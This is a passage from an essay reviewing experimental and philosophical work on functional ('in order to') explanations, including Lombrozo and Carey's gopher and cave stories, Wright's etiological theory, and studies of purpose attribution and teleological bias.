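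One version of the intention view doesn't assume that the students were mistaken about lemurs. When a person has made something, people may take "why is it like that?" as a question about that person's reasons. Fred gave his gophers pointy claws because he wanted to sell more of them. Damage to roots was his customers' reason, not his, so it seems the wrong answer to a question about his gophers. Nobody designed a wild lemur's eyes, so no maker's reasons compete with their usefulness as an explanation. This would produce high acceptance for design and natural selection and a middling rate for NICE stories, as generality would.

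The two views make different predictions if Fred stays ignorant but his behaviour becomes predictable. Suppose he regularly copies whatever sells, and what sells is regularly what kills weeds. His reason hasn't changed, so if people are looking for the maker's reason, they should be no more willing to say that the claws are pointy because they damage roots. If they were put off by a process that seemed like a one-off, many more of them should now accept that explanation.

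## Why does it matter that the process can repeat?

Lombrozo and Carey's Experiment 4 was close to this test. Fred never learns why his customers like certain gophers, but some participants read that he copies three popular features instead of one.

### One story or three

The participants were 72 members of Harvard's summer community. Half read a single NICE story, about either the gophers' claws or the dogs' glowing noses, and judged the usual five answers. The other half read two similar stories before that one. In the first gopher story, customers like gophers with big appetites because they eat more weeds. Fred doesn't know this, but he sees that gophers with a high metabolism sell best, so he engineers only those. In the second, customers like gophers with large noses, which can tell weeds from other plants by smell, and Fred again copies the feature without knowing why it sells.

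Of the 36 people who read one story, 21 (58%) accepted the functional answer. Of the 36 who read three, 29 (81%) accepted it, close to the 86% for design stories in Experiment 1. Fred's reason for making the claws pointy was the same in both groups.

Reading three stories that each mention something useful might simply make people think more about usefulness. To check this, Lombrozo and Carey gave another 18 people three accident stories, in which useful features keep turning up by mistake. Three of the 18 (17%) accepted the functional answer, compared with three of the 12 people (25%) who read just one story of this kind in Experiment 1, so repetition did not increase acceptance.

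The rise for NICE stories is less certain than it looks. Lombrozo and Carey report a chi-square of 4.19, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. They did not apply a continuity correction, which would make the test more cautious with small samples. With the correction, their counts give about 3.21 (p about 0.07). Their counts also give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 41 percentage points for the rise. An experiment would need about 67 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 58% to 81%. With 36 per group, the chance is only slightly above 50%.

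The accident stories provide weaker evidence than one would hope, because Lombrozo and Carey did not test whether the change for NICE stories (up 22 points) differed from the change for accident stories (down 8 points). A rough test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Other answers became more popular too:

| Answer | One NICE story | Three NICE stories |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 58% | 81% |
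| Intention | 69% | 83% |
| Mechanistic | 75% | 97% |

Eight more people accepted the functional answer after three stories than after one, and the increase was the same for the mechanistic answer. The mechanistic answer, that Fred had genetically modified his gophers, is plainly true in both cases, yet a quarter of the people who read one story rejected it, compared with 8% for NICE stories in Experiment 1. Lombrozo and Carey say they don't know why. They suggest that repetition made all the relevant causes seem more general. It is also possible that the one-story group was less attentive, or that reading three versions of a plot makes it easier to follow.

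The accident stories can't rule out this last possibility, because understanding an accident story better doesn't give people a reason to accept the functional answer. Experiment 2 makes it unlikely that poor understanding explains everything, but Experiment 4 lacked the counterfactual question that would have shown whether its two groups understood the claws equally well.

Someone who thinks people look for the maker's reason could also accept this result. After three stories, readers may decide that Fred's policy is to give customers whatever they want. Since his customers want claws that damage roots, the customers' reason starts to look like part of Fred's.

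### Do people who accept the explanation expect a pattern?

About half of the people who read a single NICE story accepted the functional answer. If generality matters, those people may already have thought that sellers often behave like Fred. To test this, Experiment 5 had 36 Harvard students each read one NICE story and judge the five answers. On the next page they read a second story about the same seller and rated how plausible it was, from 1 to 7.

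For example, Carl makes hats that glow in the dark because bright hats sell well, without realising that joggers buy them to be seen at night. In the second story, Carl's shop also sells introductory yoga books, which joggers buy for ideas about stretching. Carl doesn't know who buys the books, but he notices that they sell quickly and orders many more.

Twenty-six of the 36 students accepted the functional answer to the first story. They gave the second story an average plausibility of 6.23, compared with 5.50 among the ten who had rejected the answer. Among the 26, those who found the answer more satisfying also tended to find the second story more plausible (r = 0.40). Satisfaction with the intention and mechanistic answers had no such relationship with plausibility, so this correlation was probably not due to some students rating everything highly.

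Both findings are fragile. Lombrozo and Carey tested the difference in plausibility with a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. They had made the prediction in advance, but the usual two-tailed test would give p of about 0.07. With only 26 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.68. Both the two-tailed p-value and the interval are calculated from their figures.

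Students who rejected the functional answer still thought Carl was fairly likely to succeed a second time, rating the likelihood 5.50 out of 7. If people reject the explanation because the process seems like a one-off, we would expect these ratings to be much lower.

Students also judged the explanation before they saw the yoga books. Accepting that Carl's hats glow because this attracts attention might have led them to see his business as one in which useful things get copied. In that case, accepting the explanation would have made them expect a pattern, rather than the expectation leading them to accept the explanation.

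The two experiments give some support to the idea that generality matters, and Experiment 4 is the better evidence because it varied the number of examples. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva are rightly cautious in a later handbook chapter, *Causal Explanation*. They treat the causal role of the effect as a requirement, but say only that functional explanations "might call for" a general pattern.

### Explanation for Export

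Neither of Wright's two conditions requires a general pattern. If root damage led to pointy claws, it did so whether or not anything similar ever happens again. Lombrozo and Carey admit that their own two requirements, a causal role and a general process, look as if they were combined to fit the data. They therefore propose a single idea to account for both, which they call Explanation for Export, a name Godfrey-Smith suggested. They propose that explanations serve to pick out information that people can carry over to new cases to help them predict or change what happens.

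The argument starts from the premise that people need to know causes in order to change things. A falling barometer lets someone predict a storm, but tampering with the barometer won't prevent one. A benefit that played no part in producing a feature therefore doesn't explain it, which is why people reject functional explanations when a story says the feature arose by accident.

But everything has more causes than anyone could use. A forest fire started by an unattended campfire also needs oxygen, yet people explain the fire by the campfire. Forests have oxygen whether or not they are burning, so knowing about it doesn't help predict the next fire. According to Lombrozo and Carey, a useful cause is present in some cases and absent in others, is correlated with the effect, and occurs often enough to be worth noticing.

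One way to find such causes is to fit an event into a familiar pattern. One such pattern is deliberate design, in which somebody wants an effect and makes a thing that produces it. Teapots and telescopes both fit this pattern, but their makers wanted different effects. Knowing which effect the maker wanted lets people predict a good deal about the thing.

A person who knows only that pointy claws damage roots has little reason to expect Fred, a gopher seller who is unaware of this, to produce gophers with pointy claws. She would also have to know that his customers choose gophers for their skill at weeding and that he copies whatever sells. She learns both from the two extra stories in Experiment 4. She can then predict what Fred will make next from what is good for weeding. If gophers with longer tongues ate more weeds, for instance, she could expect him to end up selling only gophers with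 long tongues.

The proposal does not easily explain one of Lombrozo and Carey's own results. It is supposed to apply to explanations of every kind, and accidents are hard to predict. Yet in the accident stories of Experiment 1, 97% of students accepted the mechanistic answer, such as "Because Sally accidentally enlarged them", and their average satisfaction with it was 6.14 out of 7. No other answer to any kind of story scored higher. Lombrozo and Carey presume this was because the accident stories offered no other reasonable answer. A defender could add that the answer still tells people how caves become larger, but if so little makes an explanation exportable, it is hard to see why one NICE story is not enough.

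It is also unclear how general a process has to be, since the answer depends on how one describes it. Fred can be described as a genetic engineer who gives gophers pointy claws without knowing what they do, which sounds unique, or as a seller who makes more of what sells, which is true of most shops.

Lombrozo and Carey point out that their proposal is itself a functional explanation, since it explains people's habit of giving explanations by its usefulness to them. By Wright's rule, the proposal is sound only if that usefulness helped to create or preserve the habit. The five experiments examined which explanations people prefer, not how the habit arose.

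### Do people use explanations this way?

Lombrozo and Carey devised the proposal after seeing their results, so testing it requires new predictions. If explanations are for export, the explanation a person adopts should affect what she expects of other things. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) tested this in *Explanation and inference*, using invented plants, animals and artifacts.

Participants first learned about the narp, a plant with speckles produced by a gene called XP2. The speckles attract butterflies that help with pollination. Participants then learned about two more speckled plants. The toma's speckles come from the same gene but serve as camouflage, while the lak's come from a different gene but attract butterflies as the narp's do. Participants were told, for instance, that the narp's speckles are very dense, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely each of the other plants was to have dense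 speckles too.

In the first experiment, 252 adults explained in their own words why narps (or another invented thing) have the feature. Those who gave a functional explanation rated the item with the same function about 0.9 points higher than those who did not. This difference might arise only because some people think about functions in every task. The second experiment therefore gave 484 adults an explanation instead of asking for one. All read about both the gene and the butterflies, but half then read that narps have speckles "because of the XP2 gene" and half that they have them "to attract butterflies". The functional explanation raised the average rating for items with the same function from 5.69 to 6.07.

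Since everyone had the same facts, the difference must have come from the explanation. This also makes the alternative reading of Experiment 5 more credible, because hearing a functional explanation can change what people expect in other cases. But the effect was small, and mechanistic explanations had no comparable effect. People who read about the gene were not significantly more likely to generalise to items that shared the cause (5.67 against 5.57). Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest that participants may have found made-up genes harder to understand than butterflies. Until someone tests that, the result supports the proposal for functional explanations but gives little support to its claim about explanations in general.

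The proposal also predicts the reverse effect, that what people intend to do should influence which explanations they find good. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo tested this with 412 adults in *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*. Three groups expected to make predictions about new organisms and objects. One of these groups expected to learn whether each new item had the same function as an earlier one, another whether it had the same cause, and the third whether it belonged to the same category. A fourth group expected no such task. Everyone rated explanations of features from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). For example, the explanations for why a microorganism called a glenta rises to the surface of the ocean by day included that doing so helps it replenish its oxygen and that light-seeking receptors control its motion.

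In a second experiment, 496 adults imagined being museum assistants who had to identify what features are for, find out what produces them, or decide which items to group together. The table leaves out the category and grouping tasks.

| Task that people expected | Functional, first experiment | Mechanistic, first experiment | Functional, second experiment | Mechanistic, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
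| About functions | 7.49 | 6.64 | 7.52 | 6.19 |
| About causes | 6.57 | 7.44 | 6.90 | 7.29 |
| No task | 7.22 | 6.76 | 7.03 | 6.95 |

Functional explanations got their highest ratings from people who expected to need information about functions. People who expected to need information about causes rated mechanistic explanations higher than people who expected a task about functions or no task at all. But the category and grouping tasks raised ratings of mechanistic explanations just as much (7.46 and 7.38), so those ratings were less closely tied to the matching task. These experiments are still the most direct evidence for Explanation for Export, because the facts about the glenta stayed the same and only their usefulness changed. The effects were again small, with functional explanations scoring about half a point higher under the matching task than on average under the others. In the second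 experiment, Vasilyeva and colleagues excluded 317 people, 39% of participants, for failing a memory check. If one task led more people to fail than another, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

A different kind of evidence comes from how people judge causes. The psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. If a card is placed between the filings and a magnet, the filings press against it, but Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. When something has a goal or a function, the outcome depends less on the exact route. Lombrozo (2010) predicted in *Causal–explanatory pluralism* that in such cases people would care less about whether a cause is physically connected to its effect.

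In one of Lombrozo's stories, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, which would keep the music from playing, but Carol steps on the cord and the music starts. The music would not have started without both Alice and Carol, but only Alice's ball touched the stereo. In the first experiment, with 64 people, participants rated Alice and Carol about equally as causes when both had acted deliberately. When both had acted by accident, they rated Alice significantly higher.

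A later experiment with 192 people used stories without agents. In one story, an Australian shrimp reflects ultraviolet light because of two foods it eats. One triggers a reaction in its skin, and the other stops a third food from blocking that reaction. Some participants also read that reflecting the light keeps the shrimp from overheating and that shrimp evolved to eat the two foods for that reason. This raised their ratings of the food that only prevented the blocking, but not of the food that triggered the reaction. A physical connection mattered less to participants when they read about the function, but it still mattered.

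Lombrozo explains these results by extending Explanation for Export. On this account, people count something as a better cause if its link to the effect would survive a change in circumstances, and goals and functions tend to make such links robust. The extension fits the results, but Lombrozo introduced it when discussing them, so they do not test it independently. The effect also varied between stories. When 239 people judged a version in which nerves made Alice and Carol carry out their plans by accident, the predicted difference came almost entirely from a second story, about an order for office pens.

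Lombrozo is an author of all three papers. They support the broader idea that people prefer explanations they can use, but none of them varied how general a process was. The evidence for the narrower claim, that people accept a functional explanation more readily when the process behind it follows a pattern, still comes from Experiments 4 and 5.

### The break in the hose

Generality might also help with an old problem for Wright. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. When he switches it on, he notices a break in the hose. Before he can mend it, he breathes in the escaping gas and falls unconscious.

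The break meets both of Wright's conditions. The gas escapes because of the break, and the break is still there because it lets the gas escape, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. Wright's formula therefore implies that the break exists in order to release gas, but nobody thinks that this is what the break is for.

Godfrey-Smith gives a version without people. A small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream, and the water would wash the small rock away if it were not doing so. The small rock is therefore there because it supports the larger one, but that is not its function.

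Applying Wright's first condition only to how a thing began would exclude the hose and the small rock, since the gas did not cause the hose to break and the large rock did not bring the small one to that spot. But some functions seem to depend on what keeps a thing in existence. The scratch on the teapot began by accident and arguably acquires a function when the owner stops a restorer from removing it. Godfrey-Smith holds that a biological trait has the functions that have led natural selection to maintain it recently, whatever first produced it.

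Boorse instead defined a function as a contribution to a goal. This excludes the break, since it doesn't help the scientist achieve anything. But it includes lucky accidents, which Wright's "because" had excluded. *Accidental Functions*, a paper on this problem, gives the example of Jones, who has a silver dollar in his shirt pocket when somebody shoots at him. The coin deflects the bullet and so contributes to his goal of staying alive, but deflecting bullets is not the coin's function.

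Most of Wright's defenders have added a requirement instead. Ruth Millikan holds, roughly, that a thing has a function only if it was copied, directly or through other copies, from earlier things whose effects explain why there are copies now. She also requires selection, in which things with the feature do better than rivals without it. Hearts qualify because they descend from hearts that pumped blood. The break in the hose and the rock have no function on this view because neither was copied from anything. In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller distinguishes strong and weak versions of this kind of theory, which give selection different roles, and prefers the weak one.

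Godfrey-Smith points out that the requirement makes Wright's account less general, since something a person learns during her own life may have no line of ancestors. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a looser requirement that covers learning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* adds that selection sometimes favours things that benefit nobody. Some genes, called segregation distorters, spread by getting into more than their share of an animal's sperm or eggs, even if they harm the animal. On a selection account, getting into more than their share would seem to be their function, which many people would find odd.

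Millikan replies to such examples that she is offering a theoretical definition of "function", not describing how people ordinarily use the word. That may be a fair defence of her theory, but it doesn't help us find out what people accept.

### Would generality rule it out?

*Explanation for Export* offers a psychological reason to reject a functional explanation of the break. Hoses don't usually stay broken because they gassed the person who was about to mend them. The explanation cites a real cause, but the cause worked in too peculiar a way to be worth remembering, since knowing that it happened once doesn't help anyone predict where the next broken hose will be.

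This explanation predicts too mild a reaction. Across four experiments, between 50% and 72% of people accepted the functional answer to a single NICE story. If the break's only problem is a lack of generality, about half of people should accept that it is there because it releases gas. Philosophers who use the example assume that hardly anyone would. If they are right, people must have some other objection. They may care that the gas only kept the break in place, whereas root damage helped to bring about the claws. Or they may expect a function to benefit someone.

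Repetition would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a factory has hundreds of chlorine hoses, and small leaks get mended while large ones regularly knock out the repair crew. After a year, most of the remaining breaks are large. A manager could now predict which breaks will last from how much gas they release. The process is general, and both of Wright's conditions hold. If people still refused to say that the breaks exist in order to release gas, a causal role and a general process would not be enough for people to accept such an explanation.

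The rock in the stream is a simpler example of the same problem. Every fast river carries off loose stones and leaves wedged ones, so the process is ordinary. Lombrozo and Carey could reply that the relevant pattern is the one for rocks, which seldom lie where they do because of their effects. They do suggest that people will rarely accept functional explanations in domains where such histories are rare. But then the verdict depends on whether we treat the case as one about rivers or one about rocks, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

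No experiment appears to have asked ordinary people about either case. None of Lombrozo and Carey's 27 stories has this structure, and neither do the later studies of narps, glentas and shrimps. The rock would be especially worth testing because Experiment 1 lacks a natural object whose effect helps to explain a fact about that object without anyone's intervention. The fact concerns the rock's location rather than its shape, but the same question applies.

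An experimenter should ask people about the rock using both "because" and "in order to". If people accepted only the "because" wording, some of those who accepted Lombrozo and Carey's functional answers may have been agreeing only that the effect was a cause.

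## Is saying what a thing is for the same as explaining why it exists?

Besides using "because" and "in order to", English speakers can link a thing to a purpose by saying what the thing is *for*, which is called purpose attribution. Joo and colleagues imagine an outdated dictionary that a university department uses to hold open its conference room door. Nobody looks up words in it any more, and everyone thinks it should stay by the door. It seems reasonable to say that the dictionary is now for holding the door open, but it is full of definitions because people once wanted to look up words.

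Wright offered his conditions as an account of what it is for a thing to have a function, so on his view a thing's function always helps explain why it is there. If ordinary people agree with him, they should say that a thing is for something only when they would also accept that purpose as an explanation of why it exists.

### Straws that became wind chimes

Joo and colleagues tested this with a story in which a town turns metal tubes from drinking straws into wind chimes. On a scale from 0 to 7, half of their 800 adults judged whether a purpose explained the tubes' features, and the other half judged whether the tubes were *for* that purpose. The averages below combine this story with three similar ones, such as one about washboards and percussion instruments.

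| What people judged | Original purpose | New purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the purpose explains the thing's features | 4.92 | 3.09 |
| Whether the thing is for that purpose | 3.88 | 4.36 |

People's ratings of the explanations followed the tubes' causal history, but their ratings of what the tubes are for did not.

The original purpose scored 1.83 points higher than the new one as an explanation, a gap of about 0.9 of a standard deviation. The new purpose scored only 0.48 points higher as a statement of what the tubes are for, or about 0.2 of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for this smaller gap, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.05 to 0.9 points. We can be confident that the original purpose lost its large lead when the question changed (p < 0.001), but less confident that the new purpose overtook it.

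The questions also differed in that one was about the tubes' features and the other about the tubes themselves. A new use can explain other facts about an old object. If someone asks why the department hasn't thrown the dictionary away, "because it holds the door open" is a good answer, and it satisfies Wright's conditions. Joo and colleagues did not ask why the townspeople still keep the tubes. If they had, participants might have favored the new purpose over the old one, and a causal-history rule would allow this because the new use now keeps the tubes in the town.

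The result affects how we should read some of the research on children. Children who told Kelemen that mountains are for climbing may only have meant that people climb them. Joo and colleagues similarly point out that someone can say a mountain is for grazing goats without thinking that anyone put it there for the goats. This interpretation does not apply to children who agreed that rocks are pointy *so that* animals won't sit on them.

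All four original purposes were designed, so the experiment did not test purposes that nobody intended. Fred's gophers could be used to test one. Suppose his customers later stop caring about weeds and use the gophers only to loosen the soil of their lawns. If people judge explanations by causal history, they should still say that the claws are pointy because they damage roots, even if they now say that the claws are for loosening soil.

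### What makes people say that a thing is for something?

In three further experiments, Joo and colleagues asked only whether things were for their new purpose. They varied the facts that might lead people to agree.

| What varied | Average rating if true | Average rating if false |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody uses the thing for the new purpose (Experiment 2) | 4.18 | 2.96 |
| Everybody agrees that people should use it that way (Experiment 2) | 3.91 | 3.22 |
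| The thing is good at the new job (Experiment 3) | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Everybody both uses it that way and agrees on it (Experiment 3) | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| The thing is good at the new job (Experiment 4) | 3.19 | 1.46 |

Experiment 2, with 768 adults, tested use and agreement separately. In one version, everybody hangs the tubes up as wind chimes although nobody has agreed to. In another, everybody agrees that the tubes should be wind chimes but nobody uses them that way. Use and agreement each raised the ratings. Shared use also mattered in earlier work by Siegel and Callanan, who described an unfamiliar object that someone had made to trap bugs but that many people used to collect raindrops. Adults, and children as young as five, tended to say that it was for collecting raindrops.

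People may assume that a town would not adopt a new use unless the objects were good at it, so Experiment 3, with another 768 adults, stated whether they were. The town's practice still mattered, but mostly for objects that did the new job badly (2.92 with the practice and 2.07 without). For objects that did it well, the ratings were 4.00 with the practice and 3.83 without, so people were almost as willing to say that melodious tubes are for making music when nobody used them that way. Some people may have taken "are for" to mean "would be good for", which is a much weaker claim.

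Experiment 4 tested, with 800 adults, whether ratings depend on an object's success at a job or on a match between its make-up and that job. In one story, a manufacturer accidentally mixes five chemicals into artists' charcoal crayons. People preparing a fireworks display try the crayons because they need something that turns bright yellow when it burns. Versions of the story varied whether the five chemicals were exactly the ones that usually produce this colour and, independently, whether the crayons turned yellow. Success raised the average rating by 1.73 points. The match had no significant effect, and the reported statistics imply that any effect was probably no larger than about half a point.

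These three experiments show what raises purpose attribution, but none of them included the explanation question, so they don't show whether the same facts leave explanations unchanged. The only evidence on that comes from Experiment 1, in which use and agreement changed together.

The averages may also hide a disagreement, since an average near the middle doesn't necessarily mean that most people half agreed. In Experiment 1, ratings of what the tubes are for clustered at two levels. A reviewer suggested that "is for" might have two meanings, one tied to the maker's intention and the other to current practice. Joo and colleagues reply that they found two clusters in several of their experiments, including where they varied success, so people may have treated the scale as a yes-or-no question.

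### Why it is there, and what it does there

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that biologists mention the function of a heart to explain what a larger system does, and that most philosophers had wrongly assumed they mention it to explain why animals have hearts. For example, the beating of the heart helps explain how vertebrates circulate their blood, regardless of how they came to have hearts.

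One of Cummins's examples anticipates the wind chimes. A visitor points to the upright part of a sundial and asks why it is there. "Because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer because it gives the reason someone put it there. Now suppose that nobody put it there. Instead, an ancient building collapsed, a fragment of stone fell and stuck in a mosaic, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Cummins allows that regular use may have given the stone the function of showing the time, but he denies that the stone is there because it casts a shadow.

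People may follow Wright when they explain why a thing exists and Cummins when they say what it is for. Lombrozo and Carey allow for this possibility, noting that accounts like Cummins's make sense of the statement that hearts are for pumping blood, but cannot describe what people are doing when they explain why hearts exist by citing their function.

The division is too simple. A thing's present role explains why use and success matter, but not why agreement raised the ratings even when nobody acted on it, or why people gave the tubes' original purpose an average rating of 3.88 after everyone in the town had stopped drinking through them. People seem to give some weight to the maker's intention as well as to what the community does and thinks.

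Cummins is also stricter about explanation than most people are. He held that a function can answer "why is it there?" only for artifacts and their parts, because only those were put there for a reason. Yet 17 of 18 students accepted a functional explanation of features that had evolved. This doesn't refute Cummins, who was writing about which explanations are sound. He thought that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its being there, though a follower of Wright would reply that what earlier hearts did is highly relevant.

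### Purposes that belong to a kind

A car with a dead engine is still for driving, although it no longer takes anyone anywhere. One explanation is that people know what cars in general are for and apply this to the particular car. Korman and Khemlani (2020), in *Teleological generics*, observe that the general statement "cars are for driving" sounds true and "cars are for parking" sounds false, even though people park cars as often as they drive them. They propose that people treat some properties as part of what makes something the kind of thing it is. On this view, people treat being for driving as part of being a car, but not having a radio, even if most cars have one.

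Korman and Khemlani paired 22 names of artifacts and body parts with a main function and with some other activity, such as eyes with seeing and with blinking. People rated statements such as "eyes are for seeing" from −3 (definitely false) to 3 (definitely true). Statements about main functions averaged 2.50, and those about other activities averaged −0.67. Another group rated statements such as "eyes, by virtue of being eyes, are for seeing", and the two sets of ratings were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). The "by virtue of" ratings predicted acceptance of the simple statements better than measures of causal history, frequency or physical suitability did.

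The near-perfect match is not very impressive, because the two statements mean almost the same thing. The comparison with causal history is also unfair to Wright, because Korman and Khemlani measured history by asking whether, for example, "driving is a consequence of cars". This covers only the condition that the effect follows from the thing, which an accidental benefit also meets. People rated blinking and seeing almost equally as consequences of eyes (2.18 and 2.24), although they found it far truer that eyes are for seeing (2.88) than that they are for blinking (0.32). Korman and Khemlani did not ask whether animals have eyes because eyes see or because eyes blink, which is how Wright would separate the two.

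Their proposal may still be right, and it could explain why agreement matters for the tubes. When a town decides that its straws should be wind chimes, it may change what kind of thing they count as. People who accept the change can then infer that the tubes are for making music, because that is what wind chimes are for, even if nobody has hung one up yet.

### Two questions in one word

A "why" question can be about how something came about or what purpose it serves. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, showed 100 adults questions such as "Why does the mononykus [a dinosaur] have such a long tail?" and asked what the questioner really wanted to know. People chose the purpose 86% of the time for animals and 95% for artifacts. For non-living natural objects, such as pointy rocks, they chose how the feature came about 87% of the time.

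Another 100 adults saw the "how" and "purpose" questions without any "why" and picked the one they would rather have answered. They preferred the purpose question for animals (75%) and artifacts (92%) and the "how" question for non-living natural objects (80%). In a third experiment, people read an answer and had to guess the question without using the word "why". They mostly guessed questions about purpose for functional answers and questions about how something happened for mechanistic answers.

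Someone who prefers the mechanistic explanation of a pointy rock may therefore think only that the functional one answers a different question from the one asked. Domain could then affect people's choices even if they never use it to judge whether an explanation is true. But how people interpret the question could also depend on what they already think is true. They may hear "why is the rock pointy?" as a "how" question because they believe that usefulness plays no part in shaping rocks.

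Ambiguous questions are also common outside the laboratory. Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005) interviewed mothers of Mexican descent over two weeks about the questions their preschool children asked. Most of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose, and the mothers mostly answered with causes.

In *Understanding “Why”* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2022), a series of experiments with 880 participants, people accepted answers about a thing's purpose even when those answers were explicitly non-causal. This is a major difficulty for research on functional explanation, because a person who accepts such an answer to a "why" question may be attributing a purpose to the thing without making any claim about how it came to exist.

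### Could the wording have changed the 2006 results?

When Lombrozo and Carey asked "Why are Sally's caves large?", they did not say which of the two questions they meant.

The accident stories suggest that most students were not simply attributing a purpose. Only 17% accepted the functional answer in these stories, even though the useful features were successful and popular. Many should have accepted it if they had taken the question to be about what the features are for.

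Students could also accept more than one answer, which reduced the problem. In the design stories, most accepted both the mechanistic and the functional answer, so they must have thought that both addressed the question. Earlier studies by Keil and Kelemen made children choose between two explanations, so a child's choice could depend entirely on which question she thought the experimenter was asking.

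Ambiguity is a more serious worry for the NICE stories. If some students took the question to be about Sally's purpose and others took it to be about what led to the change, they could give different answers even if they agreed about the causal history. This would fit the stable split between students in Experiment 2.

The ambiguity of "why" would not by itself explain why acceptance rose when people read three NICE stories. If repeated talk of useful features had led them to read "why" as a question about purpose, acceptance should also have risen when they read repeated accident stories, but it did not.

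Other research suggests that the wording of a question may affect how people answer it. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* reports a study that asked Americans "How come …?" and Japanese participants "Naze?", which is closer to "Why?". The researchers could not classify 35.4% of the Japanese explanations, compared with 15.7% of the American ones, and attributed the difference mainly to the wording. The two groups also differed in language and country, so this is only suggestive. *Explanation Generation* describes a better-controlled test, in which experimenters randomly varied the order of the two words being compared in a "why" question. People's explanations related more closely to the word that came first.

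A direct test would give Lombrozo and Carey's stories to several groups and ask each group a different question. Asking "How did Sally's caves come to be large?" should make the functional answer less popular, since people associate functional answers with questions about purpose. Asking "What are Sally's large caves for?" should raise acceptance most in the accident stories, where the echoes are useful but did not make the caves large. If acceptance in those stories stayed near 17%, people would be using causal history to judge even what the caves are for, contrary to what Joo and colleagues found for straws and wind chimes.

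## What do people accept when they do not know the causal history?

Lombrozo and Carey told their readers how Sally's caves came to be large. Everyday questions rarely include that information. Someone who hears that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe must supply the history or judge without it. The explanation is unsound by Wright's rule, because photosynthesis gives off oxygen as a waste product and did so long before there were animals.

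A person might accept the explanation anyway because she has a false belief about the history. If she thinks a creator gave trees this ability for the animals' sake, for example, she is applying Wright's rule correctly to a history that never happened. Or she might not consider the history, and accept the explanation because trees produce oxygen and animals need it.

Someone who accepts that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe may believe a false history of why trees produce it, or she may not be judging by history at all. To find out which, we can ask her separately whether trees would still produce oxygen if no animal had ever needed it. If she says yes but still accepts the explanation, a false history can't be her reason. We can also teach her the true history. If she believes it and still accepts the explanation, she isn't judging by history. If she changes her mind, we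 learn less, because the lesson may have corrected a false belief or only made her think about history for the first time. Most of the children whom Kelemen told how rocks form did not change their minds, so they may not have been judging by history.

### Supplying a history

Kelemen and DiYanni came close to the first test when they found that London schoolchildren who gave purposes for natural things also tended to believe in a maker. Believing this false history may have led the children to see purposes. But the influence could also run the other way, since a child who already thinks that rivers are for fishing might conclude that somebody made them.

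Adults also supply a causal history when they are not given one. In *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts*, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2022) showed 97 adults invented animals and told them which form of a feature, such as having very many spots, was most common. Participants mentioned a function in just under half of their written explanations, and in all but one of these they described the common form as the useful one.

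In a second study, with 197 adults, half learned that the animals lived undisturbed in their natural habitat. The others learned that people had bred the animals in captivity and that a temporary accident, such as a broken incubator, had produced the pattern. The first group mentioned functions in 78% of their explanations, and the second group in 11%. People who know only that a pattern is natural tend to assume that it exists because it helps, but they mostly don't explain it this way when they know it is accidental, as in the accident stories of 2006.

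This assumption is often right, since natural selection makes useful features common. It is wrong for features that spread by genetic drift, and people can stubbornly keep it. In *Functional Explanations Link Gender Essentialism and Normativity*, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2024) told 289 adults that 87% of biological mothers have a chemical called virdexin in their blood. Some then read that virdexin is innate, a by-product of pregnancy that earlier generations of mothers also had. Others read that modern medical practices cause it. In the innate group, 91% thought that mothers have virdexin because it serves a function, compared with 14% in the other group.

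The comparison exaggerates the effect of innateness. One of the other answers was that people had done something to cause it, and the medical story made that answer clearly correct. The 91% is remarkable even without the comparison, because an innate trait can be a by-product that does nothing. Some people in the innate group then read that virdexin had persisted by chance and had never helped anyone survive or reproduce. At the end of the experiment, 60% of them still said they thought it had served a biological function in human evolution.

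People's beliefs about the past also depended on what they had read about the present. Among those who read that virdexin now reduces mothers' pain after birth, 75% thought that it had served a function in evolution. The figure was 73% among those who read that it reduces infants' pain and 56% among those who read that it has no benefit today, after allowing for what people had read about its origin. The three rates differed significantly overall (p = 0.009), but no two differed significantly when compared directly.

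This makes the two accounts harder to separate. A person may consult beliefs about a thing's history that she formed only because the thing is useful. If a researcher asks about the history after she has accepted the functional explanation, she may infer a history that fits it.

People's beliefs about God and nature are also related to whether they accept functional explanations, at least those that scientists reject as unsound. Liquin and Lombrozo asked 171 adults to judge 30 unsound functional explanations of natural phenomena and later to rate their agreement with several statements on a five-point scale. Each extra point of agreement that "Nature is a powerful being" was associated with about 50% higher odds of accepting an unsound explanation. The increase was about 20% for each extra point of agreement that God designed the traits of living things.

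Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo found no such relationship for their invented animals, but only about 13 of the 97 people in that study were creationists. Those who believed in evolution could also assume that an animal's spots had evolved by natural selection. No similar history supports the claim that the sun shines to keep us warm, so accepting that claim depends more on a belief in God or in Mother Nature.

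### Judging against the clock

False belief is a less convincing explanation for why someone accepts a statement when that person is an expert. Kelemen and Rosset (2009) first asked undergraduates to judge short explanations as good or bad. Some students had as long as they liked, while others had a moderate or a tight time limit. Those with a limit accepted more unsound functional explanations, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2020) reports that time pressure did not make students more likely to accept false mechanistic explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes.

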